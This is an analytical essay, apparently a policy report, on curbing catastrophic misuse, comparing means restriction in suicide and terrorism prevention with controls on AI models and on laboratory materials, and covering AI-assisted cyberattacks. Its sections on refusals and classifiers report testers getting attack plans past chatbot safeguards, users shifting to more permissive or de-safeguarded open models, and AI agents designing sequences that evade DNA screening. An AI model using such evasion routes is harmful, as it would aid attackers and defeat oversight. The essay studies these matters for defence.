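Suppose a lone plotter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing something that would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100. If a control on materials makes the plotter use a gun instead, with a 50% chance of killing eight people, the expected number falls to four. The control prevents 96 expected deaths even though the plotter still attempts an attack.

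The result depends on how likely the first plan was to work. If the plotter's chance had been one in a million, the expected number of deaths would have been one, and the switch would have raised it. The Southport attacker, who had made some ricin but killed three children with a knife, shows that an easy method can be deadlier in practice than an ambitious one. With these numbers, the control reduces expected deaths only if the first plan's chance of success exceeds four in a million. AI assistance that made a catastrophic method more likely to succeed would therefore make the control more valuable.

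Counting expected deaths also understates the benefit of restricting the means. A society can recover from a shooting, but perhaps not from a catastrophe, so most people would accept some increase in small attacks to avoid one enormous one.

A person who switches to an equally deadly suicide method still dies, so the overall suicide rate is the right measure of success in suicide prevention. For catastrophic misuse, the better measure is how far use of the catastrophic method falls, because a plotter who switches to a less destructive method does less harm. Restrictions have much larger effects on that measure, as the table on household gas shows. But the gain disappears if the plotter can switch to another method that is just as destructive, so controls have to cover every such method within reach.

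### Bans, licences and explosives

Controls on explosives precursors, the ordinary chemicals used to make homemade bombs, are the closest equivalent to controls on catastrophic materials. Since February 2021, European Union rules have barred sales of the most dangerous ones to members of the public who lack a licence. Sellers and online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Bombings in Europe are too rare to judge whether the rules work from a simple before-and-after count.

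A national ban does little when the material is legal and plentiful across an open border. Afghanistan had enough bombings to measure a ban's effect. In 2010 its government banned the fertiliser most common in roadside bombs, but insurgents kept getting it from Pakistan.

Research on poisons gives a better idea of which restrictions are likely to work. Lim and colleagues' review reports that Finland began requiring an occupational licence for one highly toxic pesticide in 1960, and suicides involving it fell from 1.71 to 0.32 per 100,000 by 1973. Britain and Ireland introduced licences for another pesticide in the 1970s, but deaths rose. In Britain they went from between 5 and 10 in 1971 to 30 in 1977, although numbers this small can change for many reasons. Licensed users still keep the product in farm sheds, where other people can reach it. Locking it away doesn't seem to solve this, since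 *Pharmacist gatekeeper interventions for suicide prevention* reports that safer household storage did not reduce pesticide poisoning. The same paper estimates that bans on the most dangerous pesticides could prevent about 28,000 suicides a year for less than one US cent per person.

Milder restrictions may still have some effect. After Britain limited the pack sizes of common painkillers in 1998, suicides involving one of them fell by 43% in England and Wales over roughly a decade, according to Lim and colleagues. However, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) found in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* that the limits reduced hospital admissions but had mixed effects on deaths.

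Removing a material from circulation therefore looks more dependable than regulating who may hold it. Governments can withdraw a pesticide if farmers have a substitute, but it is much harder to withdraw a chemical that thousands of factories need.

### Social and situational prevention compared

Situational measures usually work sooner than social ones. Hijackings fell within months of the new screening. In Sri Lanka, pesticide suicides were 10% below the earlier trend in 2011, 28% below in 2012 and 51% below in 2015. Replacing Britain's gas took longer because the industry had to change the supply to millions of homes. Reducing inequality or improving childhoods takes decades, though some social programmes are quicker. The Chicago school programme reduced arrests within a year, but only among the boys who took part.

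The largest effects also come from restricting the means. Gas suicides fell 20-fold in Scotland, 32-fold in West Germany and 35-fold in the Netherlands. The most effective social programme, home support for at-risk young people, achieved a five- to sixfold reduction. In the earlier probability model, with eight expected catastrophes a year, a 35-fold cut in access would lower the yearly risk from near certainty to 20%, while the best social result would lower it to 76.5%.

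Less complete restrictions have much smaller effects. The Sri Lankan bans of 2008 to 2011 halved pesticide suicides, and the 1973 measures cut hijacking attempts by 61%. Neither reduction was larger than the one READI achieved for shootings in Chicago. The gas results were exceptional because the poison disappeared from every home and nobody could order more of it. None of these restrictions came near the thousandfold reduction that would be needed if catastrophic attacks became easy.

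Neither approach clearly has better evidence. Researchers have tested social programmes in randomised trials, which no government has done with a national ban. But the trials measured robbery and street violence among volunteers, while the studies of bans counted deaths in entire populations, including people who would never have joined a programme. The studies of bans also have faults. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of 20 systematic reviews of means restriction critically low in quality, although they still concluded that several kinds of restriction work. For terrorism, the evidence on restriction comes largely from one episode in 1973, and the evidence on social conditions largely from comparisons between countries.

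How long a restriction lasts depends on what kind it is. The change in Britain's gas has lasted half a century, and nobody has had to maintain it as a suicide measure. Airport screening needs staff every day, and Sandler thinks fixed barriers encourage terrorists to invent ways past them. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers boarded their flights despite screening. Social gains can also last, as in Liberia, or fade, as in Chicago. The main advantage of social prevention over any barrier is that a person who no longer wants to kill will not look for another method.

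### Would patient, skilled attackers find a way?

Suicide and burglary may be poor models for catastrophic attacks. Much self-poisoning in Asia is impulsive, so a short delay can save a life, but someone planning mass murder may prepare for years, and a delay of a few weeks makes little difference. Breivik, for example, set himself up as a farmer before buying the fertiliser for his bomb. Terrorist groups can also share skills and money. Fahey and colleagues studied 1,019 hijackings between 1948 and 2007, of which 122 were terrorist, and found that organisational resources strongly distinguished the terrorist cases from the rest.

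The objection is partly right. In the suicide studies, restricting the means works mainly because the crisis passes, and that should not be expected to stop a person like Breivik. But situational prevention can also keep people from getting the means at all. Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and patience, but its biological weapons failed. A patient attacker still needs a usable method, and far fewer methods can kill a million people than can kill one.

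The findings on displacement also support this reply. If organised terrorists gave up hijacking for kidnapping, as Enders and Sandler believe, then screening did stop them from hijacking. They switched because other methods suited their purposes about equally well. A group that wants publicity can choose among many methods, but very few could destroy civilisation.

Patient attackers, however, can try repeatedly. If a control blocks nine attempts out of ten, someone who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of getting through. If each refusal also triggers a report, with a 20% chance that police will find and stop the person, the chance of getting through falls to 36%. Reporting refused attempts therefore makes a barrier much stronger against a persistent person. The European rules on reporting suspicious purchases of precursors are meant to add this safeguard, which was missing in Southport.

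Controls on materials are least effective against people who already have access, as Ivins did. Tighter barriers can also make insiders more useful to criminals. CREST describes how, after the port of Rotterdam improved its security, cocaine traffickers began working through port employees, who let them bypass the checks. A group that could no longer buy a dangerous material might try to recruit someone who handles it. As controls on everyone else improve, safety depends more on the loyalty and state of mind of the few people with access.

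## What do controls on AI capabilities prevent, and for how long?

No control on AI is as complete as the replacement of Britain's household gas. As of late 2026, the best-guarded models withhold much of the help that a novice would want with a biological weapon, and their filters have led at least one trained researcher to use weaker models instead. But determined users have found ways around these safeguards, and nobody can enforce limits on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Controls on models therefore mainly delay misuse. The delay is short, because the best open-weight models are now only some months behind the best closed ones. After that, the main remaining obstacles are physical.

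### How much does AI help a novice?

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to teach themselves the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no scientific instruction. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, so the trial measured their capabilities rather than the help the public could get from them.

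Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate with AI to an increase of more than two and a half times.

The AI group did get further before failing. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people with AI reached the stage than people without it, and the AI group learned to keep cells alive about six days sooner. Pooling the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong supplies, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over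 the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

AI helps novices far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with a scientific or technical background were given biology questions and programming tasks. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as people who had only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) puts both results alongside earlier studies, most of them very small.

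| Study | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Attack planning | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic trial, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot randomised trial, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | AI group did better, but too few people to tell |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 people | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
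| Hong and colleagues | 153 people | Laboratory | No significant uplift in completion, modest gains along the way |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI could help someone with basic university training in biology more than it helps a complete beginner, because the trained person can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. It also reports that the leading model on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A discontented graduate student could therefore be a greater worry than the isolated teenager discussed in earlier sections.

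Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and can't easily write down, as a barrier to misuse. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage without a teacher, but not how often. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and still failed with biological agents, which are harder to work with than most chemicals because they have to stay alive.

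In the earlier probability model, uplift raises the share of willing people who can get what they need or who succeed. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made completing the whole central sequence 1.32 times as likely. If the yearly risk of catastrophe were 7.7%, an increase of that size would raise it to 10%, and a social programme that halved the number of willing people would then lower it to 5%. So social cohesion could in principle make up for uplift this modest, but not for a tenfold increase, which would raise the risk to 55%, or 33% with the programme.

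The trial is a poor guide to which of these is closer to the truth now, because its models were about a year and a half old by December 2026. Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. The 2025 figures are better read as a minimum for current models.

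### Attempts and successes

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the five cases mentioned earlier, in which researchers used its Claude models for work on viruses or toxins that could support biological weapons. Most of the projects had links to state institutions or state funding. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It regards the cases as evidence that such research is happening and that the researchers want American models, not as evidence that an attack is imminent. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

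Social cohesion has almost no bearing on cases like these. The researchers were doing their jobs, and their colleagues and employer presumably approved. If a government turned the results into a weapon, the people who contributed might be as trusting and well connected as anyone else in the country.

The terrorist cases involve more obvious malice and much simpler weapons. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager may have used AI to plan it.

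A few chatbot users did carry out attacks. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, cites a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about explosives, and a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months working on a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with the help of an AI model.

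It is hard to tell how much difference AI made to the attacks that went ahead. Someone planning a knife attack needs little technical advice. The months of conversation may have mattered more, and ICCT cites research finding that chatbots tend to reinforce radicalisation. If that is right, AI could increase the number of people willing to attack as well as the number able to.

Organised groups have used AI for longer than most of these individuals have. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports interviews with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said the group had begun using AI years earlier. According to ICCT's summary of the same research, the militants used chatbots to improve their explosives and tactics. Boko Haram already had weapons, money and fighters, so it could act on advice more easily than a teenager acting alone.

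Sceptics can fairly say that none of this resembles a catastrophe. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, argues that many of the feared uses are still hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones. Another article from the Center considers whether AI and gene editing now justify fears about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction that have long been exaggerated. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier rather than to transform terrorism overnight.

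The record so far supports them, since the completed attacks all involved ordinary weapons. But if Amodei is right, this was partly because the attackers lacked skill, which AI could supply. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists, and 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years (reported in Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*).

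### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also add classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block exchanges that look dangerous. Anthropic also reviews conversations afterwards, restricts access, pays outsiders to report weaknesses, investigates suspicious users and protects the files that contain its models. Each layer can miss some misuse if the others catch it.

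Two of Anthropic's five cases show what a classifier can achieve. In one, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning to alter a dangerous virus. Classifiers blocked this subject on the stronger models, so the researcher did all of the work with Claude's weakest models, which Anthropic judges gave mostly clerical help. The classifiers were useful here because they pushed the researcher to a worse tool.

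In the other case, classifiers blocked requests from a service that sold dozens of life scientists access to AI models, and its operators began sending such requests to another company's more permissive model. The classifiers achieved much less here because the operators had a good substitute. A classifier on one company's model, like a control on one material, protects the public only if nothing equally useful is easy to get.

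Claude mostly complied with the requests in the remaining three cases. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. Claude helped because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. The safeguards also blocked little of the work on toxins, which Anthropic says was by design. Its classifier is meant to keep novices from known weapons that could kill on a catastrophic scale, and these users were trained scientists studying new compounds that might become painkillers. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably identify a user's intentions in such a technical field. Because Anthropic is describing its own product and can count only the misuse it noticed, the failures it reports are more informative than the successes.

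An outside test, which did not cover biology, gave a harsher result. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible plans, two for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards responded in every case, for example by refusing or suspending an account, but the testers got past them. Each plan took less than 12 hours. None of the information was new, but GAO thinks gathering it and turning it into a plan would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

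Investigators tried each platform only once, according to ABC News, and all four companies say they have improved their safeguards since. Getting past the safeguards in all four attempts is consistent with a true success rate as low as 40%. The testers also had nothing to fear from a suspended account, while a real plotter might have worried that the company had called the police. Even so, it would be unwise to rely only on safeguards that failed every time in a small test, and the same may be true of biological safeguards, which GAO did not test.

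A larger test by Tech Against Terrorism covered 27 leading models and almost 2,500 requests drawn from real terrorist material. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) reports that about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help. Open models whose safety controls had been removed complied with almost every request. The safety controls on an open-weight model therefore last only until someone removes them, and that person can share the altered copy with everyone else.

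### Accounts, bans and trusted users

A company that runs its own model can also look for patterns across many conversations and ban accounts. In May 2026 Anthropic banned everyone it had linked to the service for life scientists and worked with partners to take down the networks its operators relied on, but the operators were back within days. A ban may work better against a lone teenager than against a business with staff and paying customers, although the Tumbler Ridge attacker also opened a second account.

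Monitoring may be worth more as a source of warnings. One of the toxin researchers asked Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in official progress reports. This was a form of leakage that only the AI company could notice. Anthropic passed its findings about the service for life scientists to government authorities and the other AI companies affected. A foreign ministry has more options if it learns about a worrying research programme early than if it finds out from an outbreak.

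Anthropic has concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, whose identity and institution it has checked. It has already restricted a wide range of biological questions on its recent models, notably Claude Fable 5, and honest researchers bear most of the burden. Knowing who a user is is more informative than the wording of their question about a virus.

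But a biodefence researcher like Bruce Ivins would probably have passed such a check, and a government scientist working on a secret weapon could also have excellent credentials. Vetting mainly keeps out people with no professional reason to ask, which includes most lone attackers, and leaves a smaller group whom employers can get to know. Within that group, the fair management and support discussed earlier would have a realistic chance of reaching the few who might cause harm.

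### Withholding a model and guarding its weights

The strictest control is not to release a model at all. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company was already withholding its Mythos models from the general public.

Withholding a model also makes it harder to copy. Rival developers can use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says that seven laboratories in China have done this to Claude without permission since February, each time using models available to the public. It has seen no attempts on its Mythos models. A pause on release may therefore slow rival developers as well as limit users, though those developers can still make progress by other means.

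When one company pauses, it delays a capability only until a competitor releases an equally capable model. If the competitor is three months behind, the delay is three months. Each release then makes the next one easier to justify. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developer Reflection tested its Beam model in November to see whether it helped novices more than Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The test covered only written plans, not laboratory work, and had too few participants for statistical significance. This comparison makes sense for a single release, because withholding Beam would achieve little if people could get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer compares its model only with the most helpful one already available, small increases in risk could add up to a large one that nobody decided to accept.

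Theft would end a company's control even sooner. A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it has learned, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. At a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on in January, participants worried that security at leading AI companies had not kept up with the value of the weights. They thought many laboratories were still about as secure as a university department or a start-up. As a company's other safeguards improve, a hostile government has more reason to steal the weights instead.

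### How long is the adaptation buffer?

Helen Toner argues that even if all of these layers worked perfectly at every company that sells access to its models, they would hold only for a while, because the cost of building a model with a given ability falls sharply each year, even as the best models get more expensive. She observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done just a couple of years later on a laptop with a good gaming chip.

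A policy aimed at the most advanced systems, such as a limit on exporting the best chips, can keep up with this because there are never many of them. But for catastrophic misuse, the concern is a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, governments could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

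Toner was answering *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for treating dangerous AI much as governments treat nuclear material. They propose to track advanced chips, secure the weights of models that people could misuse, and build safeguards into models to keep them from helping attackers. Toner accepts nearly all of their premises: AI may make massively harmful attacks much easier, enough people would attempt them, society can't reliably stop them, and a single success could be catastrophic. She disagrees with them about whether anyone can restrict access indefinitely and how much freedom people would lose in the attempt.

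The argument for nonproliferation is strong when one release of a pathogen could kill billions, because better hospitals and a faster response might not be enough, and each further year the capability stays out of general circulation is a year without that risk. This is a reason to want permanent restriction, but it does not make such restriction possible. Toner has the better case on whether it is possible, given Toner's point about falling costs and the fact that AI has no equivalent of the scarce material that has kept nuclear weapons to nine states.

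The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Toner supports short delays before dangerous capabilities spread, and has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two rather than a permanent ban. Developers can lengthen this delay, called the adaptation buffer, by holding models back. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner, so that work on defences starts earlier.

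The lag between a new closed model and its open equivalent has been shrinking. In 2025 Toner put it at "months or years". By August 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) described open-weight models as rapidly closing the gap, and as already equal or superior in some fields. By December the best open-weight models were some months behind overall. The lag that matters is for a particular dangerous ability, and it could be longer or shorter than the overall lag. It might be longer if developers excluded the most sensitive biological data from training, such as data linking a virus's genes to how easily it spreads.

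Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help a novice make a known pathogen. If so, the buffer has probably ended, because an open-weight model some months behind the frontier in December 2026 is well ahead of anything available in early 2025. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that Toner's starting date was too early, at least for laboratory work. Nobody can say exactly when the buffer began, or therefore how much of it is left.

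A few months is very little time for most of the measures in the earlier sections. READI's job and therapy programme took 18 months to complete. Sri Lanka's last round of pesticide bans took about four years to halve pesticide deaths, and the British government took two years after the Southport murders to respond to the inquiry's findings. Measuring the danger is slow too. Hong and colleagues took nearly eight months, from June 2025 to February 2026, to run and publish their trial, and by then the companies had newer models.

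Toner would use the buffer for measures such as closer checks on who buys dangerous materials, vaccines that work against many strains, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. Most of these take years, so a government that starts only when a dangerous capability appears will be late. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation more dangerous. Several threats could also arrive at once. All this makes each extra month of delay more valuable, though it doesn't make old restrictions any easier to maintain.

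### Who might attack first, and with what?

In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich. It examines how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It presents two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine testable predictions, which are useful in a field where most warnings are too vague to be proved wrong. Including distributors is also useful, because the websites that host open-weight models decide whether to carry altered copies without safeguards.

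GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of similar events to convert a model's test results into a numerical estimate of the risk of an attack. Some such conversion is necessary because a high score on a virology test doesn't measure how many people want to use the knowledge or could get access to a laboratory.

An attacker who used AI for a bombing or a shooting would be following an existing pattern. If there is a biological attack, the evidence on uplift and misuse suggests that the attacker is most likely to be someone with partial training. A complete novice would probably still fail, while a partly trained person is the likeliest to have been held back only by a lack of advice. An attacker who knows that AI companies report users to the police would also have good reason to prefer an open-weight model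 as soon as one is good enough. Both guesses are untested, and a group like Boko Haram, which already uses AI every day, could prove both wrong.

### Which physical obstacles remain?

An attack requires more than advice. Hong and colleagues gave their participants everything else, including a laboratory, materials and eight weeks of uninterrupted time, and about 94% still failed to complete the central tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain these resources without attracting attention.

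Physical controls can make up for the uplift from AI, because an attacker needs both a laboratory and the ability to do the work. Suppose that one willing person in 100 could get a laboratory unnoticed, and that 5% of novices with a laboratory could complete the work. One willing person in 2,000 would then succeed. If AI doubled the completion rate, one in 1,000 would succeed. If controls on equipment and materials then made a laboratory ten times harder to get, the rate would fall to one in 10,000, which more than cancels the effect of AI. All of these figures except the 5% are invented, and completing training tasks is far short of making a weapon.

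DNA synthesis is the control point that specialists mention most often. AI threatens sequence screening more than customer screening. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median expert on a test of designing sequences that screening would miss. Bettelheim and Owens describe a similar warning from researchers at several universities, who add that developers often release specialised biological models without even basic safety assessments. Screening software will have to improve along with these models. Customer screening and sales records help even when the software fails to recognise a dangerous sequence.

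Screening also has to cover nearly every supplier. If 95% of companies screened their orders, a patient buyer would look for the other 5%, possibly abroad. Companies that screened would also lose some business to those that didn't. A legal requirement in the main producing countries would remove much of that disadvantage, and it would not have to cover the billions of conversations people have with AI models.

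Manual skill is a less durable obstacle than it seems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites systems in which a language model planned an experiment and machines carried it out, and AI agents have outperformed the median expert at programming laboratory equipment. If automated laboratories start selling this as a service, customers will no longer need the manual skill themselves. The companies that run these laboratories could then become a control point like DNA suppliers, provided they check their customers and the work those customers request.

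For conventional attacks, the obstacle is still getting the weapon. The plans GAO obtained called for explosives, drones or firearms, which a chatbot can't supply, so the rules on explosives precursors matter as much as they did before chatbots. Physical controls are least effective against the state laboratories in Anthropic's cases, because some of them appear to have their own dangerous pathogens and the facilities to handle them.

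Physical controls have one lasting advantage over controls on models, because they can still be tightened after someone finds a loophole. A supplier can refuse the next order and a government can withdraw a licence, but no one can recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it. However, physical controls also burden every legitimate laboratory.

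## Is the answer different for cyberattacks?

Social prevention can do more against ordinary cybercrime than against biological attacks. Many offenders are teenagers seeking status among other gamers, and each one who stops prevents some harm, whereas a single release of a pathogen could cause a catastrophe. But the people best able to shut down a country's power grid or hospitals mostly work for foreign governments or criminal groups abroad, and trust and welfare in the victim's country do not influence them. Limits on the most advanced AI models would not have stopped the wave of attacks in autumn 2026 either, because the attackers used cheap AI against familiar weaknesses. Basic security would have prevented nearly all of the damage.

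### Cyber and biological attacks compared

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Many (one website that sold attacks had tens of thousands of users) | Very few known attempts |
| Usual motive | Profit, service to a state, status or ideology | Ideology or grievance, or military advantage for a state |
| Attacker's location | Often another country | Anywhere with materials and a laboratory |
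| Can the victims recover? | Usually, with backups and repairs, though people may die in the meantime | Only in part, and a contagious agent may keep spreading |
| Is one success enough for a catastrophe? | Rarely, unless the attack spreads through software that many organisations share | Possibly, if the agent is contagious |

Most people who break into computer systems want something that a catastrophe would not give them. In May 2021 the operator of the main fuel pipeline to the US east coast shut it for several days after a ransomware attack, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The criminals responsible said they wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. Government hackers usually want secrets or an advantage in a conflict, and political activists are often satisfied with taking a website offline. Far more people carry out cyberattacks than try to use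 pathogens, but probably a much smaller share of cyberattackers want mass death.

One successful cyberattack is rarely enough to cause a catastrophe, so reducing the number of attackers matters more. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe took ten successful attacks in a year, halving the number of attackers cut the risk from 28% to 0.8%. That calculation assumed that attacks succeed or fail independently, but when thousands of organisations run the same program, one flaw can expose all of them. NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. An attack like that behaves more like a contagious disease, and having fewer attackers gives much less protection against it.

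### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers used AI agents with software originally written to test an organisation's defences. They ran it on cheap open models, or on commercial models reached through illegal resellers. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

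The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited and said the AI tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. AI mainly saved them effort. An AI agent works faster than a person, searches more thoroughly and costs little to run, so it may take only minutes to find a mistake that nobody had noticed for years. The NCSC thought basic security measures could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier.

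The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, describes similar campaigns around the world since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The targets included government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure. The attacks quickly combined several minor configuration errors to take control of a system. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI identified no attackers and announced no arrests. The FBI also didn't say how many incidents there were, so the size of the increase is unclear.

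The NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but not to change their goals fundamentally (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). If that is right, social prevention would have to reduce the number of attackers just to keep the risk from rising.

The finding that attackers exploit only old weaknesses may not hold for long. On 1 December the NCSC warned that AI had become much more capable of cyberattacks, after two models solved the hardest practice network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the network contained no planted flaw. The NCSC also expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

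### Attackers in other countries

A more trusting and equal Britain would not change the life of a ransomware criminal in Russia or a government hacker in North Korea. Even fairly local cybercrime crosses borders. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) cites an unpublished analysis of one website that sold attacks. Of 1,521 attacks on targets in the Netherlands, 731 came from inside the country, so reforming every Dutch customer would not have prevented the other 52%. The foreign share is probably much higher for ransomware and espionage.

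Better jobs in the attackers' own countries could persuade some skilled people to give up crime. A legal salary can compete with many small criminal businesses, since most sites that sell attacks make very little money. It is less likely to tempt the owners of the most successful sites, such as vDOS, which reportedly made them over $600,000 in two years, or ransomware groups, which can collect millions from one victim. Government hackers already have jobs. Remote hiring would also be risky, because North Korean agents have used false identities to get remote work at Western companies.

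A government's attitude matters more than the labour market for the criminals it tolerates. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 suspected members of the ransomware group REvil at the request of the United States, so it could evidently find such people when it wanted to. Cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. Diplomacy is therefore an unreliable form of prevention, but one government's decision could affect a larger number of serious attackers than years of social programmes in the countries they attack. Diplomacy may also be the only measure that can change the aims of hackers employed by a state.

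### Teenagers who drift into cybercrime

The case for social prevention is strongest for young offenders. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) interviewed some for a 2017 report, and their average age was 17, according to ITPro's *Why young hackers turn to crime (it's not for money)*. They hacked mainly for the challenge and the respect of others online. One who had gone to prison said hacking "made me popular". Many had started on websites or forums about game cheats or modifications, according to BBC News' *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*. The NCA's report drew on a small number of interviews, all with people the police had caught, so it may miss more careful or more profit-minded offenders.

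A later assessment, the National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK*, found broadly the same motives. Young offenders often learned to use the tools from online videos before joining any forum. Girls and women made up about 40% of British gamers but less than 1% of the people referred to the police's cybercrime prevention scheme. The NCA stressed that the vast majority of gamers never become cybercriminals.

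These teenagers differ from the isolated attackers in earlier sections because many of them offend in order to belong to a group. More online friends might make the problem worse if those friends admire hacking. The National Crime Agency has also warned about "Com networks", online communities of mostly teenage boys who cooperate or compete to cause harm. As with Aum Shinrikyo, the useful ties are with people outside the group, such as a teacher or an employer who values the same skills for a better purpose.

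Identifying the few who will become dangerous is difficult here too. According to the National Crime Agency, about one in five British children aged 10 to 16 breaks computer misuse law, often without realising it. Britain has roughly 5.5 million children of that age, so about 1.1 million would be breaking the law. If one in 1,000 of them went on to serious cybercrime, that would be about 1,100 people. It makes sense to teach the whole group about the law, but intensive help has to wait for a stronger warning sign, such as a child buying a cyberattack.

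Cyber Choices, the NCA's programme for these young people, explains the law and points them toward training and careers in legal computing. Police may visit someone who has acquired illegal tools, and some of the young people attend a workshop. The Netherlands has a similar scheme, Hack_Right. If such a scheme works, it can turn an attacker into a defender.

The National Crime Agency analysed reoffending among people whom the police or others referred to the programme between December 2017 and April 2025. According to AMLP Forum, their average rate of proven reoffending was lower than that of comparable offenders outside the programme. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the analysis was descriptive and used general benchmarks, such as the 32.9% of all young offenders in the justice system who reoffend within a year. A teenager who has disrupted someone's game may be less likely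 than a young burglar to be convicted again, even without the programme. Police also catch few hackers, so proven reoffending could miss most of their offences.

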